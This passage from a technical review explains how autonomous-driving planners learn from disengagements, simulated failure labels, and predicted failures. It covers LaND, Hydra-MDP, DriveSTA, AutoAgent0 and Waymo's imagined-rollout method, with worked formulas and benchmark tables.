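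Kahn and colleagues tested LaND on 2.3 kilometres of sidewalk that weren't in the training data. They compared it with behavioural cloning, which trains a network to copy recorded steering commands, and with a reinforcement learning method, which learns by trial and error to avoid a penalty for each disengagement. All three were trained on the same data, except that the data for behavioural cloning excluded the last two metres before each disengagement.

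| Method | Average distance between disengagements |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 2.0 m |
| Behavioural cloning | 13.4 m |
| LaND | 87.5 m |

A third of LaND's drives were longer than 50 metres, and one was longer than 400. Neither of the other methods ever reached 50 metres. LaND's average is based on only about 26 disengagements, so the true average could be between about 60 and 135 metres, but even the lower end is far above the result for behavioural cloning.

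The data put behavioural cloning at a disadvantage, however, because it copied policies that had failed every nine metres on average. A network that copies a skilled human driver might do much better. Failures are useful to LaND because they show which actions to avoid. Kahn and colleagues also had to rebuild the reinforcement learning method and couldn't reproduce it exactly. Later work on sidewalk robots has continued to use imitation. In *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion*, He, Ma and colleagues (2026) train on recordings of people steering robots remotely and add examples of how to correct mistakes.

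In another test, LaND drove 1.3 kilometres of new sidewalk, trained on the recordings and then drove the same route again. The distance between disengagements rose from 101 to 218 metres. Disengagements fell from about 13 to 6, but a difference this large would occur about one time in six even if nothing had changed. The robot had also already trained on this route, so the test doesn't show how much the new data would help elsewhere.

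### Using imperfect takeovers from road cars

LaND treats every disengagement as a failure and ignores what the person does afterwards. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) also use the driver's correction, but assume it may have come too late or been unnecessary. Their data come from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai that a neural network drives under human supervision. Each time a driver took over, the car saved the 30 seconds before and after. Filtering left 11,162 takeovers. In the unfiltered logs, 36% of takeovers concerned navigation, 34% lane changes and 22% obstacles.

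The network in the car proposes 32 trajectories for the next six seconds and follows the one it rates highest, with a new plan ten times a second. Ren and colleagues want to improve these plans by training the network on better examples. For each recorded moment, they assemble a set of candidates:

- the 32 trajectories that the network proposed, and three randomly stretched or compressed copies of each
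- the trajectory that the car actually followed
- five versions of this trajectory in which the driver's correction begins between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds earlier.

For example, if the driver began to brake at second 10, the version with a two-second shift brakes at second 8. Some shifted trajectories leave the road because they turn a few metres too early. They can also start at a speed up to 18 km/h different from the car's own. Ren and colleagues replace trajectories that exceed this difference, and a second network, the scorer, ranks the rest.

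### How a takeover becomes a penalty

The scorer receives the driving network's internal representation of the scene and all the candidates, and gives each candidate a score s. A higher score means a better trajectory, but the scores have no unit and are not probabilities. Two loss terms determine what the scorer learns.

The matching loss rewards a high score for the candidate closest to the trajectory that the car followed:

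L_match = −λ ln( e^(s*) / Σᵢ e^(sᵢ) ),

where s* is the score of this closest candidate and the sum runs over all the candidates except the recorded trajectory itself. In ordinary driving and after a takeover, λ is 1. In the six seconds before a takeover it is only 0.1, because the recording is a less reliable example there.

The takeover penalty applies only in those six seconds:

L_penalty = ln( 1 + e^(s_rec − s̄) ),

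where s_rec is the score of the recorded trajectory and s̄ is the logarithm of the average of e^(sᵢ) over the other candidates. If these all score 0, a recorded trajectory with a score of 2 gives a loss of 2.13, and one with a score of −2 gives a loss of 0.13. Training therefore lowers the recorded trajectory's score relative to the alternatives. It doesn't specify which alternative is better, since nobody knows how the car would have fared with any of them.

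The penalty is crude near the takeover. Half a second before the driver intervenes, the recorded trajectory consists of half a second of automated driving and 5.5 seconds of the driver's correction, but the loss penalises it as much as a trajectory that is almost entirely automated. This makes sense if the driver reacted too late, but a timely correction and a good plan interrupted by a nervous driver get the same penalty. The scorer can learn to distinguish these cases only from patterns across many takeovers.

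Ren and colleagues therefore replace a recorded trajectory only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if the best candidate scores at least 0.1 higher than the recorded one. They replaced the trajectory in 34% of the examples from that period. They then retrain the part of the driving network that proposes and selects trajectories. The scorer never runs in the car, whereas LaND's predictor has to evaluate thousands of sequences at every step.

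### Results on 133 candidates and in reconstructed scenes

The researchers first tested the scorer on 15,202 moments of human driving without takeovers. It chose among 133 candidates: the 32 proposed trajectories, their 96 copies, and five altered versions of the path the driver took. The table lists how often each method picked the candidate closest to the driver's path, and the average distance between its choice and that path over six seconds.

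| Method | Closest candidate chosen | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.86% | 5.00 m |
| Fixed rules | 0.32% | 3.76 m |
| Scorer with matching loss only | 9.37% | 1.75 m |
| Scorer with both losses | 12.12% | 1.56 m |
| Best possible choice | 100% | 0.33 m |

The takeover penalty reduced the average distance by 10%, even though it applies only before takeovers and this test contains none. But the test measures resemblance to a human driver in ordinary traffic, not whether the scorer recognises plans that would make a driver take over. It also has the weaknesses of displacement error that affect open-loop failure labels.

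The closed-loop test is more informative. Ren and colleagues reconstructed 596 traffic situations from other takeover recordings, using a method that can render camera images and laser scans from positions the car never visited. A run succeeded if the car produced valid trajectories and passed the automated checks, which included collisions with road users, obstacles and kerbs. These are the success rates on the 587 usable situations:

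| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original driving network | 70.9% |
| Imitating the recorded takeovers | 75.3% |
| Training the network to maximise the scorer's scores | 77.3% |
| Replacing selected examples | 81.6% |

Replacing selected examples reduced failed runs from 171 to 108. In a separate comparison on 591 situations, the success rate was 81.4% with the takeover penalty and 77.2% without it. It was lowest, at 76.3%, when the scorer was trained to score the recorded trajectory above the car's own plan, which assumes the driver's choice was better. This result supports treating takeovers as imperfect evidence.

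The timing of the corrections also seems to matter. With shifts of up to 1.5 seconds, the success rate was 75.9%. Adding shifts of 2 and 2.5 seconds raised it to 81.5%, possibly because drivers often intervened at least two seconds too late. However, Ren and colleagues give only one result for each setting, so some of this difference could come from random variation between training runs.

Training the driving network to maximise the scores directly worked less well than replacing examples. Ren and colleagues suspect that the network then produced trajectories unlike those the scorer was trained on. The same problem could arise when LaND's planner searches through 8,192 sequences. But the sidewalk robot carries out its choice immediately, and if the choice was bad, the resulting disengagement becomes new training data. With the road-car method, this feedback comes only after engineers install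 the updated network and drivers take over again.

Ren and colleagues report no road test of the updated network. In their reconstructed scenes, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. If the car brakes two seconds earlier than in the recording, the vehicle behind won't slow down, and a collision that a real driver would have avoided counts as a failure. Pulling out in front of oncoming traffic also never causes another driver to brake or swerve, so a run can count as a success even if the manoeuvre would have alarmed everyone involved.

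## Scoring candidate trajectories with outcomes computed in simulation

When a driver takes over, the recording doesn't show how the car's other candidate trajectories would have turned out. A simulator can work this out for each one. *Hydra-MDP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner from NVIDIA that learns from such simulations. Before training, a simulator runs thousands of candidates in each recorded traffic scene. A network then learns to predict the results from sensor data. On the road, the car follows the candidate with the best predicted results and doesn't need the simulator.

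### Labels for thousands of candidates

Li, Wang and colleagues randomly sampled 700,000 trajectories from nuPlan, a large collection of human driving, and grouped them into 8,192 clusters. The cluster centres form the list of candidates, called the vocabulary. Each candidate lasts four seconds and has a position and heading for every tenth of a second. The list is the same in every scene, so it includes sharp turns even when the road is straight.

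In each training scene, the simulator moves the car along every candidate and checks five things:

- **N, no collision:** the car doesn't cause a collision.
- **D, drivable area:** the car stays within the area where it may drive.
- **T, time to collision:** the car always keeps enough time before a possible impact.
- **C, comfort:** the ride is smooth.
- **P, progress:** how far the car gets along its route, on a scale from 0 to 1.

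The simulator works with the true positions of road users and road edges. The network gets only camera images, laser scans and the car's own motion. For each check m and candidate i, it outputs a prediction q between 0 and 1, and training compares this with the simulated result y:

L = −Σₘ Σᵢ [ yₘᵢ ln qₘᵢ + (1 − yₘᵢ) ln(1 − qₘᵢ) ].

This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, summed over all checks and candidates. It puts no extra weight on failures, so the best output for N is the actual probability of avoiding a collision, given the sensor data. One minus this output is a failure probability for the candidate. A second loss trains the network to predict which candidates are most similar to the human driver's trajectory.

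### How one violation zeroes the total

Li, Wang and colleagues tested the planner on NAVSIM, a benchmark made of short scenes from recorded drives. NAVSIM combines the results of the five checks into the predictive driver model score, or PDM score:

score = N × D × (5T + 2C + 5P) / 12.

The full formula has another factor for driving in the right direction, which they left out because of a software problem.

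Here is an invented example. A cyclist is riding ahead of the car in a narrow street. Plan A keeps its speed and hits the cyclist. Plan B slows down and follows. Plan C swings around the cyclist, and two wheels go over the kerb. The simulator gives these results:

| Plan | N | D | T | C | P | Average of T, C and P | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0 |
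| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0 |

Plan C would rank first on the average alone. Multiplying by N and D reduces the scores of plans A and C to zero, however good their other results are.

On the road, the car has only predictions, which are rarely exactly 0 or 1:

| Plan | N | D | T | C | P | Average of T, C and P | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
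| A | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| C | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Plan B still wins. But a predicted 30% chance of leaving the road now only lowers the score of plan C, and Hydra-MDP adjusts how much it does so. The planner chooses the candidate with the lowest cost:

cost = −[ w₁ ln I + w₂ ln N + w₃ ln D + w₄ ln(5T + 2C + 5P) ],

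where I measures similarity to human driving. If w₁ is zero and the other weights are equal, this gives the same order as the score. Li, Wang and colleagues chose the weights by trying many combinations. In the best ones, w₂ and w₃ were typically between 0.1 and 1, and w₄ between 1 and 10. In the example, with w₁ at zero and w₂ equal to w₃, plan C overtakes plan B once w₄ is more than 2.4 times as large as the other two. These weights can therefore undo much of the strictness of the original score.

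Multiplying predictions also counts some dangers twice. Suppose a candidate has a 50% chance of a collision and is otherwise perfect, so its expected score is 0.5. T fails whenever N does, so the network predicts 0.5 for both, and the formula gives 0.5 × (2.5 + 2 + 5) / 12 = 0.40. Predicting the total directly would avoid this problem, but when Li, Wang and colleagues tried it, the benchmark score fell from 83.0 to 80.2 out of 100. They attribute the drop to the irregular distribution of the total.

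On Navtest, NAVSIM's standard test set, a planner that only imitated human driving scored 80.9 with the same vocabulary. Adding simulated labels raised the score to 83.0, adjusting the weights raised it to 85.7, and adding a label for progress raised it to 86.5. An ensemble with larger image networks reached 91.0. With a vocabulary of 4,096, the older approach of checking an imitating planner's candidates against the objects the car has detected raised the score only from 79.7 to 79.9, while learning from simulated results raised it to 82.6.

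### Training without human examples

Hydra-MDP still learns partly by imitation. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) removes imitation entirely. Its planner, ZTRS, uses reinforcement learning, which normally means trying an action and learning from the reward. An untrained planner would rarely find a good trajectory this way. ZTRS avoids this problem because the simulator has already scored all 16,384 candidates in every training scene. About 103,000 scenes require 1.7 billion scores, but the researchers can keep reusing them because the set of candidates never changes.

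The network assigns each candidate a in scene s a likelihood π(a | s). Training changes the network's weights in the direction

g = Σₐ Ψ(s, a) ∇π(a | s),

where ∇π is the direction that raises the candidate's likelihood fastest. Ψ is the simulated score, minus 0.2 if the candidate departs too abruptly from the previous plan. Li, Chang and colleagues then rescale Ψ to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. In the cyclist example, the scores 0, 0.83 and 0 become −0.71, 1.41 and −0.71, so training shifts likelihood from plans A and C to plan B. Some human influence remains, since the vocabulary consists of typical human trajectories, but the network never learns what the human did in a particular scene.

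ZTRS uses a newer version of the score, the extended PDM score:

N × D × R × S × (5P + 5T + 2K + 2H + 2E) / 16.

R measures whether the car drives in the right direction, S whether it obeys traffic lights, and K whether it keeps its lane. H measures comfort relative to the car's earlier motion, and E measures comfort relative to its previous plan. On Navhard, a set of difficult scenes, ZTRS beat a strong earlier scorer by 2.8 or 3.8 points, depending on the image network.

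### Larger vocabularies and better candidates

A vocabulary may lack a suitable trajectory for an unusual scene. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested Hydra-MDP with different vocabulary sizes in *SparseDriveV2*. Hydra-MDP's extended score on NAVSIM rose with each doubling, from 85.0 with 1,024 candidates to 87.4 with 16,384. But memory use during training rose from 9.5 to 38.9 gigabytes, and a vocabulary of 32,768 did not fit on a 48-gigabyte processor.

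They solved this by splitting each trajectory into a path, which gives the shape of the route without any timing, and a speed profile. To find the car's position at a given time, the planner adds up the distances from the speed profile and goes that far along the path. Combining 1,024 paths with 256 speed profiles gives 262,144 possible trajectories, 32 times as many as in Hydra-MDP.

SparseDriveV2 first scores paths and speed profiles separately, which takes 1,280 evaluations. It then combines the best ones and scores the resulting trajectories, of which there would be 400 if it kept 20 paths and 20 speed profiles. The first step could discard a path that is safe only at an unusual speed. Even so, SparseDriveV2 scored 92.0 on Navtest, compared with 86.5 for Hydra-MDP, when both used the same small image network. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in a simulated world, it completed 70% of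 the routes successfully.

DriveSTA does without a fixed vocabulary and generates 64 candidates for each scene. Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, wanted it to learn from good alternatives to the human's trajectory as well as from the trajectory itself. They create these by shifting the endpoint forwards, backwards or sideways and bending the rest to fit. At a fraction r of the way from the first point to the last, the shift is

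(6r⁵ − 15r⁴ + 10r³) × u,

where u is the shift at the endpoint. If the endpoint moves two metres to the left, the middle moves one metre, and the start stays where it is.

The researchers simulate thousands of alternative trajectories per scene and keep 3,072 from across the range of scores. In the recorded scenes, 49% of the trajectories they kept scored 100 and 34% scored zero. They select up to 32 varied, high-scoring alternatives as examples for the planner. In 55% of the scenes with such examples, at least one scored higher than the human's trajectory. DriveSTA learns to propose trajectories like these examples, refines each proposal and scores the results.

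Rao and colleagues compared DriveSTA with other recent planners. The table lists the two best results on each test, including those from planners with extra training data.

| Test | Best | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Navtest, PDM score | DriveSTA, 95.6 | FPD-Drive, 95.5 |
| Navtest, extended score | WA-JEPA, 91.7 | DriveSTA, 91.3 |
| Navhard, extended score | DriveZero, 57.1 | DriveSTA, 56.1 |
| HUGSIM, closed-loop driving score | DriveSTA, 46.7 | DriveZero, 46.6 |

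DriveSTA's narrow leads could be due to chance. Rao and colleagues trained each version only once, and on Navtest they report the best of several evaluations on the test scenes.

DriveSTA also scores higher than human drivers on Navtest. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) reports a score of 94.8 for the recorded human drivers. The humans caused no collisions and never left the drivable area, whereas DriveSTA lost 0.7 points on the collision check and 0.9 on the drivable-area check. DriveSTA made up for this by scoring 93.4 on progress, compared with 87.5 for the humans. Progress has a weight of 5/12, so this difference is worth about 2.5 points. A planner can therefore have a higher total score than a human driver and still cause more collisions.

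### Too few near-misses in the training data

A scorer learns little from candidates that are obviously safe or obviously dangerous. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* with two planners, DiffusionDrive, which proposes 20 candidates per scene, and MeanFuser, which proposes eight. In the training scenes, 16.6% of DiffusionDrive's candidates and 8.4% of MeanFuser's cause a collision, and similar shares leave the drivable area. Most of the others are safe and overlap heavily.

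The scorer has the most difficulty near the boundary between passing and failing, where two trajectories a few centimetres apart can have opposite labels. A fixed vocabulary contains many failing trajectories, but few are close to this boundary in any one scene.

Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore create near-misses and violations on purpose. They start from the human's trajectory and gradually shift it sideways towards the edge of the drivable area. If the human stayed two metres from the edge, the new trajectories include one that stays 0.6 metres inside it and three that go 0.2, 0.5 and 1 metre past it. They also move the car forward along its path until it stops half a metre short of the vehicle ahead or overlaps it by 0.2, 0.6 or 1 metre. The simulated car doesn't follow a planned trajectory exactly, so they simulate many shifts and choose the smallest one that produces the intended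 distance.

They left both planners unchanged and trained only the scorer. These are the extended scores on Navtest:

| Choice of candidate | DiffusionDrive | MeanFuser |
|---|---|---|
| Planner without the new scorer | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| Scorer trained on the planner's candidates | 89.7 | 90.1 |
| Same, plus random trajectories | 89.7 | 90.2 |
| Same, plus designed near-misses and violations | 90.1 | 90.4 |
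| Best candidate in hindsight | 95.9 | 94.3 |

The improvement from the designed trajectories is small but larger than the variation between training runs. With MeanFuser, the share of test scenes in which the car broke a rule that sets the score to zero fell from 3.70% to 3.35%, a drop of about 43 scenes out of 12,146. Progress and lane keeping became slightly worse.

Failures seem to be most useful when they are close to a trajectory that passes, and simply adding more of them doesn't help. Random trajectories made almost no difference for DiffusionDrive and little for MeanFuser. Rao and colleagues also trained DriveSTA's scorer on stored trajectories from the full range of scores, including many failures. In a direct comparison, this lowered the PDM score by 0.1 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

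Li, Zhang and colleagues also changed the loss to emphasise rare failures. For each yes-or-no check, the loss is

−(1 − p)² ln p,

where p is the probability that the network gave to the actual result. Like the weighted losses described earlier, this inflates the predicted risks but keeps their order. If 10% of similar candidates fail, the loss is lowest at a predicted failure probability of 31%. A true risk of 1% becomes 15%. Because the total also includes progress, the planner will give up more progress for safety than the score itself requires.

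### The safest-looking of 64 candidates

When a planner chooses the lowest of many risk estimates, it tends to choose one that is too low. Suppose all 64 candidates in a scene have a true failure risk of 10%. The network's estimates contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of three percentage points. On average, the lowest of 64 such errors is 2.34 standard deviations below zero. The chosen candidate therefore has an estimated risk of about

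10 − 2.34 × 3 = 3%,

although its true risk is still 10%.

The errors can also make the planner choose the wrong trajectory. If one of the 64 candidates has a true risk of 5% and the others have a true risk of 10%, the planner picks the safer one only about 27% of the time. The safer candidate's estimated risk is lower than that of any given alternative about 88% of the time, but it must be lower than all 63 for the planner to pick it.

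The errors aren't independent, because similar candidates share many of them. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, the lowest estimate would be about 6.5% instead of 3%. The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. For a vocabulary of 8,192 with independent errors, the lowest error is about 3.8 standard deviations below zero.

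Ordinary calibration removes only part of this bias. Across all scenes, candidates with an estimated risk of 3% may fail 3% of the time, because most of them come from quiet roads. But the same estimate is probably too low when it is the lowest of 64 in a scene where the others average 10%. Engineers can check for this by comparing predictions with outcomes only for the candidates the planner chooses. They can use the results to correct the estimated risk of the chosen candidate, but this doesn't help the planner choose better.

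Improving the choice requires smaller errors in the estimates. Averaging three scorers with independent errors would reduce the standard deviation from 3 to 1.7 points and raise the lowest estimate in the first example from 3% to 5.9%. Li, Wang and colleagues report that Hydra-MDP's ensemble scored 91.0 and the better of the two single networks they list scored 90.3, though part of this gain may come from better perception.

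Before refinement, the best of DriveSTA's 64 candidates scored 99.75 on average, while the one it chose scored 94.76. The chosen candidate scored zero in 1.86% of scenes. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because the best candidate in hindsight may depend on something the car can't know yet, such as whether the vehicle ahead will brake. The gap also doesn't measure the bias, since Rao and colleagues don't report the predicted scores of the chosen candidates.

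In another comparison, they tested the refinement step with and without simulated alternatives as examples. Adding the alternatives raised the score of the best candidate trajectory from 96.9 to 99.8, but the score of the one the scorer chose rose only from 93.2 to 94.8.

A scorer also makes larger errors on candidates unlike those in its training data. DriveSTA's first scorer, trained on unrefined trajectories, achieved 94.4 when choosing among unrefined candidates and 93.5 when choosing among refined ones. The second scorer, trained on refined trajectories, achieved 93.9 on unrefined candidates and 94.7 on refined ones. Rao and colleagues therefore simulate the refined candidates again during training and give them new labels. Hydra-MDP doesn't need this step because its candidates never change.

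### What replayed traffic leaves out

Like the reconstructed scenes that Ren and colleagues used, Navtest and the simulations behind DriveSTA's labels replay recorded traffic, so other vehicles do not react to the autonomous car. The simulations therefore count some collisions that a real driver would have avoided by slowing down, for example when the autonomous car merges into a gap. A scorer trained on many such labels learns to favor trajectories that wait.

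The aggregate score can add to this caution. A stationary car that passes every check except progress scores 7/12, or 0.58. A candidate that makes full progress but has a risk r of a collision or of leaving the road has an expected score of about 1 − r. The planner will therefore stand still if every moving candidate has a predicted risk above 42%. Under the extended score, a stationary car gets 11/16, and the threshold falls to 31%. Labels that exaggerate the danger of moving can raise the predicted risks above this threshold, so that the planner stands still when a human would drive on.

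ZTRS, which learns without human examples, drives cautiously. In Rao and colleagues' comparison of 14 planners on Navhard, it made the least progress but was among the better ones at avoiding collisions.

Löwens and colleagues at Bosch and the University of Lübeck tested how much a planner needs to see of the current traffic. They used DrivoR, which generates and scores its own candidate trajectories, and replaced its camera input with stored information from up to ten earlier drives at the same place. This information describes the road and how busy it tends to be, but not where other road users are now. The planner also received the car's current speed, acceleration and navigation command. They retrained DrivoR with these inputs and compared it with the original planner and a version that had neither cameras nor stored information.

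| Test | Cameras | Memories | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navtest | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| Navhard | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| HUGSIM, nuScenes routes | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, with added road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| Bench2Drive, driving score | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |

On Navtest, the planner lost only 2.6 points when it could not see the current traffic. Löwens and colleagues attribute this partly to the car's initial motion. If the human driver had already begun to brake for a red light, the planner could continue braking without seeing the light. It also drove more slowly where traffic was usually dense. Within four seconds, a slower car meets fewer other road users, so it avoids many collisions without reacting to them.

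The results show that reacting to traffic adds little to DrivoR's Navtest score, not that DrivoR ignores traffic when it has cameras. A planner trained on labels from the same kind of simulation may likewise gain little from learning to react, although this experiment didn't test that directly.

Simulating traffic that reacts to the car isn't enough to fix the problem. Navhard has reactive traffic, and the planner with memories still scored within two points of the original. The difference was much larger on Bench2Drive, where the car starts from a standstill, drives longer routes and has to deal with its own earlier mistakes. It was also large in RealEngine when the simulation included road users who weren't in the recording, though that test had only 21 scenes.

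The best scorers also perform less well in closed-loop tests. DriveSTA scored 95.6 on Navtest but completed only 56% of each route on average in HUGSIM, which includes aggressive drivers. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that recorded traffic can't show how other road users would respond to a different plan, and call for more tests with reactive traffic.

### When no candidate is safe enough

A planner that always follows the best-scoring candidate will follow a bad one when all of them are bad. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' tests, all 20 of DiffusionDrive's candidates left the drivable area in about 0.7% of scenes. The aggregate score helps little in such cases, because a plan that clips a kerb and one that hits a pedestrian both score zero. The separate predictions can distinguish a collision from a road departure, but not a light collision from a serious one.

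*AutoAgent0* (2026) presents a monitor for this situation that works with existing planners:

1. Additional detectors and a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, look for objects that the car has missed or wrongly detected.
2. Fixed rules give each candidate a score based on the PDM score and reject those below a threshold. The car follows the best candidate that passes.
3. If none passes, the vision-language model chooses a recovery manoeuvre, such as braking, creeping forward, steering around an obstacle or reversing. The software generates trajectories for it with different speeds and distances.
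4. The same rules check these trajectories. If they fail, the model receives the reasons and can revise the manoeuvre.
5. If it finds no acceptable manoeuvre, the car stops.

The researchers tested the monitor with SparseDriveV2 on Fail2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with unusual situations, and added its parts one at a time:

| Version | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
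| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With rule-based checks | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With improved object detection | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| Same, with perfect object detection | 90.3% | 0.110 |

Rejecting unsafe candidates prevented almost four fifths of the collisions, but the car completed slightly fewer routes because it often had no other candidate to follow and stopped. Recovery manoeuvres let it continue, but led to nearly three times as many collisions as stopping. Whether the manoeuvres are an improvement depends on how serious the additional collisions are, which the table doesn't show.

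The choice of manoeuvre also matters. When the software picked one at random, the car completed 73.0% of routes and had 0.21 collisions per route, both worse than without recovery manoeuvres. In a separate test on 160 routes, SparseDriveV2 alone completed 63.8%. A monitor that braked whenever the car came too close to others reduced this to 55.6%, while the full *AutoAgent0* system raised it to 83.8%.

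Object detection limits how well the rules work, and perfect detection would have raised the success rate by another seven percentage points. The vision-language model also takes seconds to choose a manoeuvre. At 50 km/h, a car travels 14 metres every second, so this kind of recovery is better suited to a car that is stuck or already slowing down than to a sudden emergency.

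## Stopping imagined trajectories that are predicted to fail

Simulating thousands of candidate trajectories in every scene takes a lot of computing, and learning from real drives is slow and can be dangerous. A learned world model can replace some of the simulation and real driving. *Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning Of Agent Control Policies* (Refaat and Ding, 2022), a Waymo patent application, describes how to train a driving policy partly on trajectories that neural networks generate. Researchers call these trajectories imagined because no car or simulator carries them out. If a failure predictor predicts that an imagined trajectory will fail, the training software stops extending it.

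Three networks generate the trajectories. Each receives an observation and an action:

- The observation network predicts the next observation.
- The reward network predicts the reward, a number that measures progress on the task.
- The failure network predicts whether the task would fail.

Refaat and Ding define failure for a car driving to a destination as colliding with another road user, getting stuck, breaking road rules or arriving too late. They train the failure network on recorded steps with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, using a label of 1 if the observation showed a failure. The network therefore outputs the probability of failing in the next step, which is the hazard from the survival formula.

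Some of these failures are hard to predict from one observation. An image of a stationary car doesn't show how long it has been stopped, and the network can predict a late arrival only if the observation includes the remaining time. *InDRiVE* (2025), a method for training driving world models in the CARLA simulator, defines failure more broadly, including hitting a static obstacle, leaving the road and crossing any lane marking, so an ordinary lane change counts as a failure.

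### Critics and Q values

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise its return, the sum of all future rewards. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward three steps away counts for 0.9³ = 0.729 of its value.

The Q value of an action is the expected return if the car takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Refaat and Ding train several pairs of networks, each with an actor that proposes an action and a critic that estimates that action's Q value. The car takes the action with the highest estimate. *Terrain-adaptive locomotion skills using deep reinforcement learning* (2016) introduced this design for simulated characters.

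To train a critic, engineers need a target for each recorded step, usually the reward the car received plus γ times the critic's own estimate for the next situation. That estimate is poor early in training. *Model-Based Value Estimation for Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) therefore introduces model-based value expansion, which adds some imagined steps after the recorded one and uses the critic's estimate only at the end of them.

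### When to continue and when to stop

Let r₀ be the recorded reward, r₁, r₂ and so on the predicted rewards, and Q the highest value that any of the critics gives to the last imagined situation. If the failure network predicts no failure within H steps, the target is

y = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H Q.

If it predicts failure at step F, imagination stops there and the target contains no critic value:

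y = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(F−1) r_(F−1).

Suppose that γ is 0.9, every reward is 1, H is 3 and the critic's final value is 8. The two targets are

- without a predicted failure: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 × 8 = 8.542
- with a predicted failure at step 2: 1 + 0.9 = 1.9.

The difference of 6.642 is the value of the future the car would lose. The imagined steps also reduce the effect of errors in the critic. If the critic's estimate is too high by 1, the target is too high by 0.729, compared with 0.9 under the usual method.

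Refaat and Ding's formula leaves out the reward for the failing step, while their text and one of their claims include it. With a reward of 1, including it raises the second target from 1.9 to 2.71. The omission matters more if failure carries a penalty. *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024), which trains a driving policy with a world model, gives a collision at v metres per second a reward of −1 − v. At 10 metres per second this is −11, which would lower the target to 1.9 − 0.81 × 11 = −7.01, but software that followed the formula would omit the penalty and leave the target at 1.9.

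Without a penalty, the rule works only if the car can expect positive reward from driving on. Suppose every reward is −1 and the critic's final value is −8. The target is then −8.542 for driving on and −1.9 for failing, so the policy learns to prefer an early crash. Refaat and Ding's examples avoid this problem because the reward in one is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, and the reward in the other measures progress.

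The rule also treats every failure alike, so a predicted late arrival ends the imagined drive in the same way as a predicted collision. Separate penalties can distinguish failures, but engineers have to choose them carefully. *From Imitation to Exploration* deducts between 20 and 25 points for leaving the lane by more than 3.5 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h would lose only about 15 points for hitting a stopped vehicle, so it would score higher by hitting the vehicle than by swerving that far to avoid it.

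### What false alarms and missed failures teach

The critic's estimate always moves towards the target, but the actor learns only from actions to which the software has added random variation, and only if the target is higher than the best current Q value. In that case, the actor's output moves towards the action the car tried.

Suppose the best current Q value is 8 and the car tries a slightly different action:

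| | Correct target | Target used | Effect on the critic | Effect on the actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 8.542 | 1.9 | Value falls | Ignores a good action |
| Missed failure | 1.9 | 8.542 | Value rises | Moves towards an action that fails |

The critic minimises squared error, so its estimate settles near the average target. If the failure network wrongly predicts failure in 5% of otherwise identical cases, the estimate will be about 8.21 instead of 8.54. If a situation always ends in failure and the network misses half of those failures, the estimate will be about 5.2 instead of 1.9.

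Missed failures are more dangerous than false alarms, but training may correct them sooner. A policy that has learned to take a failing action will take it and fail, and the recordings then contain the right label. Correcting missed failures this way is undesirable on a real road, where it would mean crashing. A false alarm makes the policy avoid the situation, so it rarely collects the data that would show the alarm was wrong and may remain too cautious in some places for a long time.

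False alarms also become more common as the imagined drive gets longer. If the failure network has a 2% false-positive rate at each step and its errors are independent, it will wrongly stop about 18% of safe drives within ten steps.

### Hard and soft stopping

The failure network outputs a probability, so deciding whether to stop a trajectory requires a threshold, which Refaat and Ding don't specify. If engineers choose 0.5, the software treats a 40% risk of failure the same as no risk, and a 60% risk the same as certain failure.

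A soft alternative weights the rest of the future by the probability of surviving to see it. If p is the predicted probability of failure at step 2, the target in the example is

y = 1.9 + (1 − p) × 6.642.

| Predicted failure probability | Hard stop at 0.5 | Soft weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.54 | 7.88 |
| 40% | 8.54 | 5.89 |
| 60% | 1.90 | 4.56 |
| 90% | 1.90 | 2.56 |

If the predicted failure probabilities are right, soft weighting gives the correct average target. It is also less sensitive than a hard cutoff to small prediction errors. For example, raising the prediction from 49% to 51% lowers the soft target by 0.13 and the hard target by 6.64.

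The probability of surviving several risky steps is the product of the survival probabilities at each step. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion* (2018) uses this approach with a world model that includes a network for predicting the probability that a state ends the episode. The method gives later returns less weight as the accumulated probability that the episode has already ended increases.

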